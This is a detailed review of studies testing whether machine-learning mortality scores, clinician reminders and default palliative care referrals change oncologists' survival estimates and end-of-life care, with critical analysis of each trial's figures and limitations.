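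These recommendations were also looser than real referrals. The questionnaire defined a treatment as appropriate if nothing in the case ruled it out. Doctors recommended drug treatment for the cancer in 82.5% of their answers and hospice in 55.8%, so they must have recommended both in at least 38%. Alcorn and colleagues point out that patients generally have to choose between the two.

### The lung cancer vignettes

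The second experiment, which used random assignment, tested how to present a prediction. It was led by Ravi Parikh of the University of Pennsylvania, who had also led the development of the Penn score. In Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, 51 American oncologists who treat lung cancer read three vignettes, which are short invented cases. All three described patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer.

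The researchers based each patient's benchmark survival on the Lung Cancer Prognostic Index, a published scoring system, and adjusted some of the figures after consulting five specialists. The three benchmarks were 4.5 months for a man who had lost 50 pounds in three months and had several brain metastases, 21 months for a woman still working as a waitress, and 35 months for a woman who exercised regularly and whose tumour had a treatable mutation.

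For each case, the doctors estimated life expectancy in months. They also said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and whether they would discuss advance care planning, which means working out with a patient what care they would want if they became too ill to decide. They then read the same case with one added sentence, described as the output of a predictive algorithm, and answered again. The sentence took one of three forms:

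- a range in months, such as a life expectancy of 18 to 24 months;
- a comparison with the doctor's own patients, such as a "poor prognosis" relative to the rest;
- both together.

Each doctor saw each form once, and the researchers randomised which case it went with. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 33% of the benchmark:

| What the doctor saw | Accurate estimates | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
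|---|---|---|
| The case alone | 54.9% | |
| Case and comparison with own patients | 56.8% | +2.0 (−11.1 to 15.0) |
| Case and range in months | 82.3% | +27.4 (16.8 to 38.1) |
| Case, range and comparison | 88.2% | +33.4 (23.9 to 42.8) |

Across all three forms, accuracy rose by 20.9 percentage points, to 75.8%. That average understates the effect of a figure in months, because a third of the answers came after doctors saw only a comparison, which barely helped. Adding the comparison to the range produced only three additional accurate answers out of 51, which could easily be chance.

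The researchers, not an algorithm, wrote these predictions, and they centred each range on the benchmark they then used to mark the answers. For the 21-month patient, any estimate between about 14 and 28 months counted as accurate, so a doctor who copied any number from the predicted range of 18 to 24 months would be marked right. The study therefore tests whether doctors take up advice, but not whether they should follow a real model. Six of the 51 answers given after both kinds of information, and nine of those given after the range alone, still fell outside the accepted limits.

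The Chicago doctors were right 20% of the time, but the researchers compared each of their estimates with one real patient's survival. That is much harder to predict than the lung cancer benchmark, which was the median survival for a type of patient, so the 54.9% doesn't mean that these doctors predicted survival better than the Chicago doctors.

The accuracy rates also combine estimates that were too long with those that were too short, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from correcting optimism. The doctors' estimates became more alike for the sickest patient, but for the other two, the increase in agreement could have been chance.

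Each doctor answered twice within minutes, so some might have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. The doctors who saw the comparison-only form provide a rough check on this. They also answered twice, but their accuracy rose by only two points, so the large gains must have come mostly from the figure in months.

### Why a comparison alone did not help

Parikh and colleagues included the comparison because of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge options against a reference point. They thought that knowing how a patient compared with others might help doctors decide which patients to prioritize, even if the model's absolute numbers were poorly calibrated.

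Comparing a patient with others gives the doctor little new information. A lung cancer specialist can tell that a man with brain metastases and severe weight loss has a worse prognosis than most patients. In SUPPORT, doctors ranked their patients as well as the model did. To turn "poor prognosis" into months, a doctor also has to know how long their typical patient lives, which is what an overoptimistic doctor gets wrong. A doctor who doubles every patient's true life expectancy still ranks them perfectly, so no comparison between patients would reveal the error.

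Displaying scores as a list of the highest-risk patients may help a busy clinic decide whom to talk to first, but it would do little to correct doctors' survival estimates. The Johns Hopkins tool drew the patient's curve over the curves of every other patient in the database, so doctors could see both its actual values and how it compared with the others. The lung cancer results suggest that the doctors benefited mostly from the actual values.

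### Why better estimates left referrals unchanged

In the vignette study, each of the two recommendations could have changed 153 times, once for each doctor and case. About two of the answers on advance care planning changed, and about one of those on palliative care. Part of the explanation is that many doctors had already said yes before they saw a prediction:

| Benchmark survival | Recommended advance care planning | Recommended palliative care | Doctors who had not recommended palliative care |
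|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 98.0% | 94.1% | 3 of 51 |
| 21 months | 82.4% | 72.5% | 14 of 51 |
| 35 months | 64.7% | 43.1% | 29 of 51 |

For the sickest patient, a prediction could have changed the minds of at most three doctors about palliative care and one about advance care planning. That left almost no room to see an effect in the kind of patient for whom a score meant to correct overoptimism should make the most difference.

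That ceiling can't explain the other two cases, in which doctors withheld a palliative care referral 43 times. Guidelines recommend early palliative care for all three patients, but the doctors were evidently reserving it for those with less time left. A prediction that a patient will probably live 30 to 40 months supports the decision to wait. These doctors may have departed from the guidelines even though their prognosis was right, and a more accurate prognosis would not correct that.

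A better estimate changes a decision only when it moves the patient across the doctor's cutoff. Suppose a doctor refers patients who are expected to live less than a year. Correcting the sickest patient's estimate from eight months to five, or the healthiest patient's from 20 months to 30, makes it more accurate, but the doctor would still refer the first patient and not the second. Parikh and colleagues suggest such a cutoff as one explanation. Another is that doctors kept to the decision they had made a minute earlier. A yes-or-no question also wouldn't show whether a doctor now felt more urgency about a referral they had already recommended.

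The doctors' high starting rates may partly reflect who took part. More than half of the 51 were professional contacts of Parikh, and nearly all said they were comfortable referring patients to palliative care. Parikh and colleagues note that the rates were higher than in practice, perhaps because people behave better when they know they are being studied. They cite research in which 40% of patients with advanced cancer died with neither palliative care nor advance care planning. Less willing doctors would have had more room to change, but the survey can't show whether a prediction would have led them to change.

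The survey also asked which single factor, such as symptoms, the patient's ability to manage daily activities, or how far the cancer had spread, had contributed most to each estimate. After seeing a prediction, doctors named the algorithm in 30 of 153 answers (19.6%). They named it in 31.4% of answers for the 21-month patient and 13.7% for each of the others, perhaps because her case offered the least obvious clues. These answers could understate the algorithm's effect, since doctors may not always notice or admit what has influenced them. The doctors could also type a reason for each decision, but the paper's main results cover only the factors behind their estimates, so the explanations for the unchanged decisions are largely the researchers' own.

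Parikh and colleagues conclude that algorithms should explain their predictions, since doctors may distrust an unexplained number. Explanations might persuade the minority who ignored the range in months. But most doctors accepted the figure and still recommended the same care, so distrust of the prediction can't be the main reason decisions stayed the same. Explanations can also fail to protect doctors from bad advice. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) describes another vignette study, in which systematically biased predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate even when the model explained its predictions.

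The same gap between prediction and decision has appeared with real patients. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), a risk score in a Dutch emergency department ranked patients well (AUROC 0.84), but treatment plans changed for only one of the 644 patients whose doctors could see it. Parikh and colleagues also suggest that doctors may hold back from referring patients because they lack time or staff, problems that a better survival estimate would not solve.

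## The Penn Medicine trial: a risk score combined with reminders to oncologists

In the two experiments with written cases, most doctors accepted a computed prediction and then recommended the same care as before. Researchers at Penn tried to influence the care itself by using a mortality risk score to select patients and reminding their oncologists to hold serious illness conversations, which are structured talks about prognosis, goals and preferences. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) wrote that these conversations are rare because oncologists overestimate survival and have routines that are hard to change. They designed the system to address both problems.

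### What the oncologists received

The score came from the Penn gradient-boosting model described earlier. Every Thursday morning, the model estimated the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Each clinician then received an email with the number of conversations they had recorded in the past four weeks and a comparison with their colleagues. The email's wording depended on whether the clinician had recorded more or fewer than eight conversations and whether they were among the top ten.

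The email linked to a secure web page that listed up to six of the clinician's highest-risk patients for the coming week, excluding anyone with a predicted risk below 10%. For each patient, the page showed the author and date of any earlier conversation and a box to tick to decline a reminder. Clinicians who did not tick it got a text message on the morning of the visit prompting them to consider a conversation, unless one had taken place in the previous two months.

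A threshold of 10% is low, and Penn's clinicians had chosen 30% for the earlier trial run. If survival followed the exponential curve that fitted the Sydney patients, someone with a 10% risk of dying within six months would have a median survival of more than three years. Most flagged patients were much sicker, with a median predicted risk of about 35%.

Manz and colleagues do not mention the probability in their description of the web page, so the doctors apparently saw patients' names but not their probabilities. This kind of information, which only ranks patients, barely improved doctors' survival estimates in the lung cancer vignettes.

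### The stepped-wedge design

The trial took place in nine cancer clinics, which the researchers combined into eight groups. No group had the system for the first four weeks. Two more groups then switched to it every four weeks, in random order, until all eight had it from week 17. This is called a stepped-wedge trial, in which every clinic gets the intervention and only the timing is randomised.

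The design lets researchers compare each clinic with its own past and with clinics that were still waiting during the same weeks. The second comparison matters because conversations might have become more common everywhere for some other reason.

The drawback is that the control and intervention periods contain different mixes of patients. From the control period to the intervention period, the share of visits made by myeloma patients fell from 21% to 5%, while the share made by patients with gastrointestinal cancers rose from 5% to 20%. The raw percentages therefore reflect both the system's effect and differences between cancers. The researchers adjusted for clinic and calendar period to separate the two.

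All the clinicians, including those in the control clinics, had trained in a standard conversation guide at least three months before the trial. For about a year, they had also received weekly emails showing how their number of conversations compared with that of anonymous colleagues, which continued until their clinic switched to the intervention. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding a redesigned email, a list of patients and a text message to training and peer comparison.

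### More conversations

The researchers counted a conversation if a clinician filed a note using the standard template within 28 days of a visit. They included only a patient's first visit in each four-week period and left out patients who already had a recorded conversation. The first report covers 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients between June and November 2019. Conversations followed 3.6% of flagged patients' visits in the control period and 15.2% in the intervention period. The adjusted difference was 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 15.5).

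Some of that rise could come from doctors using the template for talks they had previously recorded elsewhere. Other notes in the advance care planning section of the record followed 2.2% of flagged patients' visits in the control period and 2.3% in the intervention period, so doctors had not simply moved those notes into the template. But they could have started using it for talks they had previously described only in ordinary clinic notes, and the trial would have counted those talks as new.

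Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics for 40 weeks and 20,506 patients:

| Recorded conversations | Control | Intervention | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 1.3% | 4.4% | 2.09 (1.53 to 2.87) |
| Visits by flagged patients | 3.4% | 13.5% | 2.62 (1.84 to 3.72) |
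| Visits by unflagged patients | 0.9% | 3.0% | 2.07 (1.52 to 2.82) |
| Patients who died | 19.5% | 31.4% | 2.44 (1.35 to 4.42) |

The raw percentages suggest a larger effect than the adjusted analysis does. The rise from 3.4% to 13.5% is an odds ratio of about 4.5, while the adjusted odds ratio is 2.62, which would raise the control rate to only about 8%. The difference presumably reflects variation between clinics and changes over time.

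The evidence that the effect lasted is also weaker than the evidence that it occurred. After week 16, no clinics were still waiting to receive the intervention, so the next 24 weeks can be compared only with earlier periods. The follow-up ended on April 20, 2020, a few weeks into the coronavirus pandemic, which gave oncologists a new reason to ask patients about their wishes.

These conversations increased especially sharply among patients covered by Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, from 0.9% to 5.2% of visits. Manz and colleagues suggest that an automatic list may counter biases that had kept clinicians from starting them. That would fit Gramling and colleagues' finding that palliative care clinicians overestimated survival more often when the patient was Black or Latino. However, Medicaid patients were one of several subgroups the researchers tested, and the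 difference could be due to chance.

Even with the system running, 86% of visits by flagged patients led to no recorded conversation, and more than two-thirds of the patients who died never had one on record. Manz and colleagues suggest that doctors may have lacked time or not recorded conversations in the right place, and that the score may have wrongly flagged some patients.

The trial's own records give some support to the idea that time pressure limits serious illness conversations. Kolla, Chen and Parikh (2023), in *Time of Clinic Appointment and Serious Illness Communication in Oncology*, analysed 55,367 visits and found that the rate of these conversations fell from 2.1% to 1.5% over the morning and from 1.2% to 0.9% over the afternoon. A doctor's estimate of how long a patient will live should not depend on the hour of the appointment, so tiredness or a late-running clinic is a more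 likely cause of this decline than optimism. However, patients or families may have had wishes that the analysis could not take into account.

### The deaths the score missed

Before the trial, the researchers tested the score on new patients. According to Physician's Weekly, a news site for doctors, the model ran in the health record in March and April 2019 without showing clinicians its results. It scored 24,582 patients, of whom 4.2% died within 180 days. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall, ranging from 0.74 for patients with brain and nerve cancers to 0.96 for those with breast cancer. Breast clinics treat many people with early, curable disease, which makes the few who are dying easier to pick out.

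The model's probabilities were accurate up to about 10% and too high above that. In the original test by Parikh and colleagues, the gradient-boosting model had understated risk, so the error had reversed direction between 2016 and 2019. The error probably did little harm in the trial, which used the score mainly to rank patients, but it would mislead a doctor who took the score as a patient's actual chance of dying.

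At a threshold of 40%, the score flagged 2.5% of the patients, and 45.2% of those died within 180 days. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 27%. According to an accompanying editorial, the score missed most of the deaths and about half of the flagged patients were still alive after 180 days, so clinicians might prefer to use it for conservative steps such as serious illness conversations.

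The trial's lower threshold caught more of the deaths, and the 2023 report gives enough figures to work out how many:

| | Died | Alive at end of follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 795 | 1,466 | 2,261 |
| Not flagged | 622 | 17,623 | 18,245 |
| Total | 1,417 | 19,089 | 20,506 |

Of the flagged patients, 35% died, compared with 3.4% of the others, so the score separated the two groups well. But there were eight times as many unflagged patients, and that 3.4% came to 622 people, or 44% of all the patients who died. If doctors had relied on the list alone to decide whom to talk to, they would have passed over all 622.

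These figures count every death up to the end of follow-up, so they are not a strict test of a 180-day prediction. A patient who died eight months after a low score counts as a miss, although the score was right about the first six months. The true sensitivity at 180 days could be higher than 56%. The score was also recomputed every week, so a patient it had not flagged in July could have been flagged in September if they had come back to the clinic.

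### Conversations with patients the score had not flagged

Doctors also had more conversations with patients who were not on their lists. The relative increase was almost as large for these patients (adjusted odds ratio 2.07) as for flagged patients (2.62), and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Unflagged patients accounted for 752 of the 1,262 conversations in the intervention period because there were so many more of them.

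Manz and colleagues suggested in 2020 that clinicians had learned from the system to think about the risk of death more generally, and had begun to notice patients with a poor prognosis whom the algorithm had missed. If so, the score might reduce overoptimism even where it made no prediction. The trial provides no direct evidence of this because nobody asked the doctors about these patients' prospects.

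The emails could be a simpler explanation. They counted conversations with all patients, so talking to an unflagged patient helped a doctor's ranking as much as talking to a flagged one. Every clinic had already received peer comparisons for a year without reaching these rates, but the new emails were worded differently and came with a list and a text message. Doctors who used the template more often may also have become quicker at it, or more likely to use it to record conversations they would have had anyway.

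Some of the spillover could come from how the researchers classified visits. Scores changed from week to week, so a doctor might see a name on the list, wait for a better moment, and have the conversation at a later visit when the patient's risk had fallen below the threshold. Also, the 2020 report describes the list as up to six names and the 2023 report as six or more, so the 2020 report may have counted some patients with a risk above 10% as unflagged.

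If doctors had become better at recognising dying patients, the extra conversations should have gone mostly to unflagged patients who later died, whereas if they were trying to raise their totals, the conversations should have been spread more evenly. The published figures are not detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations. They show only that 419 of the 1,420 conversations in the whole study (29.5%) were with patients who died.

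### Treatment near the end of life

The 2023 report also compared the care of patients who died. The researchers assigned each patient to the control or intervention group according to whether their clinic had the system at the time of their last visit:

| Among patients who died | Control | Intervention | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic therapy in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.57) |
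| Enrolled in hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% | 1.42 (0.78 to 2.59) |
| Average hospice stay | 23.9 days | 25.5 days | 1.26 (0.67 to 2.37) |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% | 1.04 (0.54 to 1.98) |
| Died in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% | 1.72 (0.70 to 4.24) |

Use of systemic therapy was the only one of the five outcomes that clearly differed between the groups. Systemic therapy here means chemotherapy or checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack a cancer.

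The result depends on very few patients. In the control group, 24 of 231 patients had systemic therapy in their last two weeks, compared with 72 of 957 in the intervention group. At the intervention group's rate, about 17 control patients would have had it, roughly seven fewer. Without adjustment, chance could easily explain this difference.

The adjusted odds ratio of 0.25 implies a much larger effect than the raw ratio of about 0.70. Adjustment is right in principle, because the two periods had different mixes of cancers. But it meant spreading 24 control patients over eight groups of clinics, an average of three each, and estimates from such small numbers can vary widely. The adjusted ratio is also lower than the ratios for flagged patients (0.37) and unflagged patients (0.84) analysed separately, which is another reason to doubt its size.

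The raw fall in therapy during the last two weeks of life was also larger among patients the score had not flagged. Among patients who died, the rate fell from 8.3% to 7.2% for flagged patients and from 12.9% to 6.3% for unflagged ones. The trial report's totals for unflagged patients don't match those it gives for the other outcomes, but the fall is larger either way. Doctors received no text messages about the unflagged patients, so it is hard to credit the score with most of the change.

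*Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology* (2024), a later analysis of the same trial, compared spending on 1,187 flagged patients who died by December 2020. In their last six months of life, care cost an average of $378 a day in the intervention group and $450 in the control group. The adjusted difference was $75 a day (95% confidence interval $14 to $136), or about $13,700 per patient, and systemic therapy accounted for the largest part. Spending on hospital care and hospice did not differ between the groups.

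The lower spending is consistent with the finding on therapy, but it was measured in the same clinics, with a similarly small control group. The reported total savings of $13 million imply about 950 patients in the intervention group, which leaves roughly 240 in the control group.

The finding that hospice use did not change is uncertain for the same reason. The confidence interval for the odds of enrolment runs from a moderate fall to more than a doubling. The trial did not measure patients' mood, their quality of life, or whether their treatment was what they wanted.

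### Score or reminder?

The trial did not record the doctors' survival estimates, so it can't show whether the system made the doctors less optimistic or only prompted them to act on a prognosis they already knew.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of the rest of the intervention. Manz and colleagues acknowledge this, and suspect that the opt-out reminder may have been the most powerful component. The score was still useful for choosing which patients the reminders were about, but it could do that without persuading doctors of anything.

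Reminders often work without a risk score. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of nudges to clinicians, most of them reminders or alerts. In the pooled randomised trials, nudges roughly doubled the odds of a recorded discussion (odds ratio 2.20, 95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.18). Penn's adjusted figure of 2.62 lies within that range, so a reminder might have achieved about the same result even if the score did not influence doctors' beliefs. The comparison is loose because results varied enormously between studies and none of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias.

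Penn kept the reminders after the trial. In *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication*, Penn researchers Takvorian, Bekelman and colleagues (2021) set out a plan to improve on them by adding nudges for clinicians, patients or both. They assumed that the original system had counteracted doctors' optimism, but the first trial had not tested this.

In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) randomised 66 clinical teams and, separately, their 4,450 patients, who all had a predicted 180-day mortality risk of at least 10%. Every team received the text reminders. Half of the teams also received weekly comparisons with their peers, and half of the patients received a message with three questions meant to prepare them for a conversation.

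| Added to the reminders | Conversation within six months | Palliative care referral within six months | Aggressive care among those who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.2% | 8.4% | 46.9% |
| Peer comparison for clinicians | 11.5% | 8.0% | 41.9% |
| Questions for patients | 11.5% | 8.1% | 39.5% |
| Both | 14.1% | 7.6% | 42.7% |

Neither addition made a difference alone. Together they raised the conversation rate by about three percentage points, a result that was only just statistically significant (P = 0.049). The published ratio of 1.55 can mislead because it measures how much better the two nudges worked together than their separate effects would predict. Multiplying it by those separate effects (0.95 and 0.99) gives a conversation rate about 1.46 times that of the control group.

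Adding peer comparisons to the reminders had no further effect, which suggests that the comparisons were not the main reason for the increase in conversations with flagged patients in the first trial. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the researchers had fewer patients than intended. They had also planned to count conversations with all patients, flagged or not, which could have helped explain the earlier spillover, but the main results cover only flagged patients.

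The rate was 11.2% over six months in the new trial, compared with 13.5% of visits in the first, but the trials differed too much to tell from these figures whether the reminders had lost some of their effect. Patients in the new trial were less ill, with a median predicted risk of about 18% compared with 35%, and the trial included more clinics and more kinds of oncologist.

The patients' answers suggest that some late treatment may result from patients' own wishes rather than doctors' estimates. About half of those who were sent the questions replied. Of these, 88% wanted to know "all the details" and 62% were willing to go through "everything" for the chance of a longer life. Even with an accurate prognosis, a doctor might still give a patient in this second group chemotherapy near the end of life.

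Every team in the follow-up trial had the score, so the trial could not test reminders without a score. A trial at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, also led by Manz, came closer. It used no mortality score and selected 1,051 patients because they were about to start a treatment associated with a poor prognosis. HealthDay's *Patient clinician directed nudges increase rates of serious illness conversations* (2026) gives the rates of recorded conversations as 10.7% with no nudge, 16.7% with a reminder to the clinician, 10.6% with a message to the patient, and 17.3% with both. Only the combination was reported as significantly better than no nudge, but according to *Pathways to advance targeted and helpful serious illness conversations*, from the Center to Advance Palliative Care (CAPC), the clinician reminders accounted for most of the effect.

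The Boston researchers also used software to search the free text of clinicians' notes, which raised the control group's rate of documented conversations from 10.7% to 22.6%. Standard documentation had missed more than half of the conversations, and Penn's low starting rates may be undercounts for the same reason. Even by this broader count, the clinician reminders were associated with an increase of about six percentage points, so they probably did more than change where doctors recorded conversations.

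A simple rule based on treatment may therefore be enough to choose which patients to remind doctors about. A score could still choose better, but a trial to show that would have to give some doctors a list from a score and others an equally long list from a rule, then ask both groups how long they expect the patients to live.

More conversations did not lead to more palliative care referrals in Penn's follow-up trial. The group with the most conversations had the fewest referrals, though the difference was well within chance. Poco and colleagues found a significant increase in palliative care consultations or referrals in only five of the 19 studies that measured them. After a reminder, the doctor still has to start the conversation and then make the referral separately. Researchers working with Tennessee Oncology, a group of community cancer clinics, removed the second step by making the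 referral automatic unless the doctor objected.

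## The Tennessee Oncology trial: referral to palliative care unless the doctor objects

A default referral can go ahead even if the doctor still expects the patient to live for years. The doctor does not have to notice that the patient might benefit, raise the subject or place the order.

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of default referral at Tennessee Oncology, a network that treats an estimated 37% of the state's cancer patients. The trial was run by the lead researchers of the lung cancer vignette study in 15 of the network's clinics from November 2022 to December 2023. All 562 patients had stage III or IV lung cancer, or a digestive cancer other than colorectal. The researchers randomised whole clinics because most clinicians worked at only one. Seven clinics, with 296 patients, used default referral, and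 eight, with 266 patients, continued as usual.

### From flag to phone call

Every Sunday, an algorithm scored the patients who had appointments in the coming week. Research staff then checked the chart of each flagged patient and removed those whose score was wrong or who had died, entered hospice or already booked a palliative care visit.

In the default clinics, the patient's clinician then received a message in the health record's inbox explaining why the patient qualified. A clinician who objected had 48 hours to reply and give a reason. If the clinician didn't object, a nurse phoned the patient, introduced palliative care using a script and offered a visit. Patients with higher scores got more urgent appointments.

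Clinicians in both groups could refer patients whenever they liked. For two years before the trial, all of them had received reports comparing their referral rates with their colleagues'.

The algorithm gave patients weighted points for risk factors that suggest a need for palliative care, rather than predicting death. The researchers adapted it from the 2022 palliative care guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. Patients with stage IV cancer needed one point to qualify, and those with stage III cancer needed two. The median score was 2 and the highest was 20.

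### What the default changed

| Outcome | Usual care | Default referral | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative care visit within 12 weeks | 8.3% | 43.9% | 8.9 (5.5 to 14.6) |
| Death within 24 weeks | 32.7% | 31.1% | |
| Systemic therapy in the last 14 days, among those who died | 16.1% | 6.5% | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.7) |
| Hospice referral less than 3 days before death, among those who died | 13.8% | 9.8% | 0.6 (0.3 to 1.1) |

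When planning the trial, Parikh and colleagues expected the share of patients with a palliative care visit to rise from 27% to 44%. The default group came very close to 44%, but the effect was twice as large as expected because so few patients in usual care had a visit, even after two years of peer comparisons.

Clinicians opted out for 31 of the 296 patients, or 10.5%. Patients turned palliative care down much more often. Of the remaining 265 patients, 99 did not agree to a visit.

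When clinicians had to refer patients themselves, about 8% of the patients got to palliative care, but when referral was the default, clinicians let it stand for about 90%. Overoptimism doesn't easily explain so large a gap, because a clinician who thought a patient had too long to live for palliative care could have said so in a one-line reply. Lack of time, inattention and reluctance to raise the subject fit better. But doctors can accept a default without thinking about it, so their not objecting doesn't prove that they agreed.

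Clinicians most often opted out because they judged the patient's symptoms or loss of function not severe enough, a reason they gave for 12 patients. They thought referral was too early for seven patients and cited obstacles particular to the patient for another seven. Some of the 19 objections about severity or timing may reflect overoptimism, but the researchers did not ask clinicians how long they expected patients to live.

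The default also narrowed the gap between cancer types. Under usual care, 17.2% of patients with digestive cancers and 5.5% of those with lung cancer saw palliative care. With the default, 46.2% and 43.3% did. The rate rose from 3.9% to 53.0% among patients not recorded as non-Hispanic White and from 9.4% to 41.3% among non-Hispanic White patients, although chance could explain the difference between these two increases.

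Clinicians in the usual care group hardly took need into account, at least as measured by the points. Of their patients with more than three points, 9.5% had a palliative care visit, compared with 7.8% of those with three or fewer.

### Treatment, hospice and quality of life

In the usual care group, 14 of the 87 patients who died had systemic therapy in their last two weeks, compared with six of the 92 who died in the default group. The difference is based on just these 20 patients. At the usual care rate, about 15 patients in the default group would have had therapy in that period, nine more than did. Parikh and colleagues treated this as an exploratory outcome. They report a borderline P value of 0.05, but the confidence interval suggests a much clearer result, which is hard to reconcile with that P value.

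The fall in late therapy is also large for the number of extra patients who saw palliative care. The default led to a visit for about 36 more patients in every 100. If only these extra visits reduced late therapy, and patients who died were as likely as the others to have had a visit, a fall of 9.6 percentage points among all patients who died would require a fall of about 27 points among the extra patients seen. Only 16% of the usual care patients had late therapy, so the extra patients would have to have been much more likely than average to get it without the visit.

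Chance may therefore account for part of the fall. The inbox message may also have changed some doctors' beliefs about a patient's outlook, and with them the treatment, whether or not the patient had a visit. Parikh and colleagues point out that the fall was larger than the 2.9-point fall in the Penn trial of reminders, but both figures come from too few patients to show which approach works better.

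The researchers found no difference in quality of life or in whether patients felt heard and understood, but their surveys were poorly suited to detecting one. Of 269 patients in the survey group, 158 completed a questionnaire at the start, and 78 of those (14% of the patients in the trial) completed another at 24 weeks. Many of the others had died. The comparison was also not fully randomised, because it was between patients in the default referral group who had received palliative care and a random subset of usual care patients. Patients who accept palliative care may have worse symptoms than those who decline it, which would hide a benefit.

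Earlier trials, mostly at academic hospitals, did find that early palliative care improved quality of life. Patients in those trials had up to six visits during follow-up, whereas patients in Tennessee who received palliative care typically had about three.

### Default orders in hospitals

A much larger trial, led by Katherine Courtright at Penn and published in 2024, tested the same strategy in 11 US hospitals between 2016 and 2018. The patients were 65 or older and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. The hospitals switched in random order to a system that automatically ordered a palliative care consultation, which doctors could cancel. The main analysis covered 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours.

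With the default, 43.9% of patients had a consultation, compared with 16.6% under usual care, and they had it about a day earlier. The 43.9% happens to match the Tennessee figure. According to HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain*, doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of the orders, so nearly half of the patients had an order that was left in place but never carried out. The trial deliberately added no staff, and Penn Medicine's *Scalable strategy increases inpatient palliative care* suggests a staff shortage as one reason for the missed consultations.

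The main outcome, length of stay, did not change: the difference in the median was −0.5% (95% confidence interval −3.5% to 2.5%). Penn Medicine reports that stays were 9.6% shorter for patients who had a consultation only because of the default. That estimate is compatible with the main result, because these patients made up only about a quarter of the default group. A 9.6% fall among them would shorten stays by roughly 2.6% overall, which is within the confidence interval. But the estimate comes from a secondary analysis in which these patients had to be identified by inference.

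Patients in the default group did have 40% higher odds of leaving hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order and 30% higher odds of going to hospice. Hospital deaths were about equally common in both groups. The SUPPORT intervention had not changed do-not-resuscitate orders, so Courtright's results give some support to Lynn's later argument for running care near death on autopilot.

### The Mayo Clinic's screening tool

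At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, researchers also used machine learning to choose patients but left the treating team more to do. *Improving the delivery of palliative care through predictive modeling and healthcare informatics* (2021) reports that their model predicted which hospital patients needed a palliative care consultation, with an AUROC of 0.91 in routine use. The protocol, *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*, describes a trial in 12 nursing units at two hospitals, where the algorithm identified patients for a palliative care specialist to review, which could lead to a recommendation for a consultation.

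*Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (2023) reports that patients in the intervention group had palliative care consultations at 1.44 times the usual rate (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.92). Their odds of returning to hospital within 60 or 90 days were also about a quarter lower, though the researchers call this evidence exploratory. The analysis included only 1,717 of the 2,544 patients assigned to a group, and the trial continued into the first months of the coronavirus pandemic.

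A relative increase of 44% is worthwhile but much smaller than the increases from default referral. In the hospitals Courtright studied, consultations rose to more than two and a half times the usual rate, and in Tennessee, visits rose to more than five times the usual rate.

Mayo's later pilot in primary care shows where patients are lost when a doctor has to act on a recommendation. Each week, specialists reviewed the 40 patients with the highest scores, and they judged a consultation appropriate in only 18% of cases. They messaged the doctors of 142 patients. The doctors ordered consultations for 72, and 37 patients completed one during the pilot. Among the few doctors who answered a survey, the most common reason for not referring was that the patient was not interested. One said that some families found a referral easier to accept when told that an algorithm had suggested it.

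The Tennessee results are typical of automated identification systems, which have affected access to palliative care more than later outcomes. *Automated EHR Alerts Strengthen Palliative Care Access*, a summary of a 2026 review of these systems, reports that the strongest effects were on consultations and recorded care planning, with weaker effects on hospice use, intensive care admissions, length of stay and families' psychological wellbeing.

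### Need or risk of death?

Neither default trial used a prediction of death to select patients. Tennessee's algorithm counted signs of need, and Courtright's used age and diagnosis. Still, 32% of the Tennessee patients died within 24 weeks, close to the 35% of flagged patients who died during the Penn trial's follow-up. Much of that is probably because the Tennessee trial included only patients with advanced lung or digestive cancers. A hospital can therefore find a group of patients with a high risk of death without a mortality risk score, although a doctor could not use Tennessee's points to identify which third of them would die.

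Patients' symptoms and distress do not always correspond to how long they have left to live. A score with a 30% threshold would miss a patient in severe pain with a 5% risk of death and flag a comfortable patient with a 40% risk. Weissman and Greer (2024), in *Use of Machine Learning to Optimize Referral for Early Palliative Care*, raise this objection to a programme that used machine learning to find cancer patients likely to die within a year, so that palliative care could start at least six months before death. They argue that relying only on estimated survival probably excludes patients who would benefit from palliative care starting at diagnosis.

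The case for using mortality is mainly practical. Hospitals can find out who died, so researchers can calculate a score's sensitivity and calibration. There is, however, no agreed measure of need. According to *Defining and measuring unmet palliative care needs among people with life-limiting illness*, some studies define unmet need by a patient's symptoms or concerns and others by the absence of a referral. Nobody can say what share of Tennessee's flagged patients needed a specialist, because no later event shows who did.

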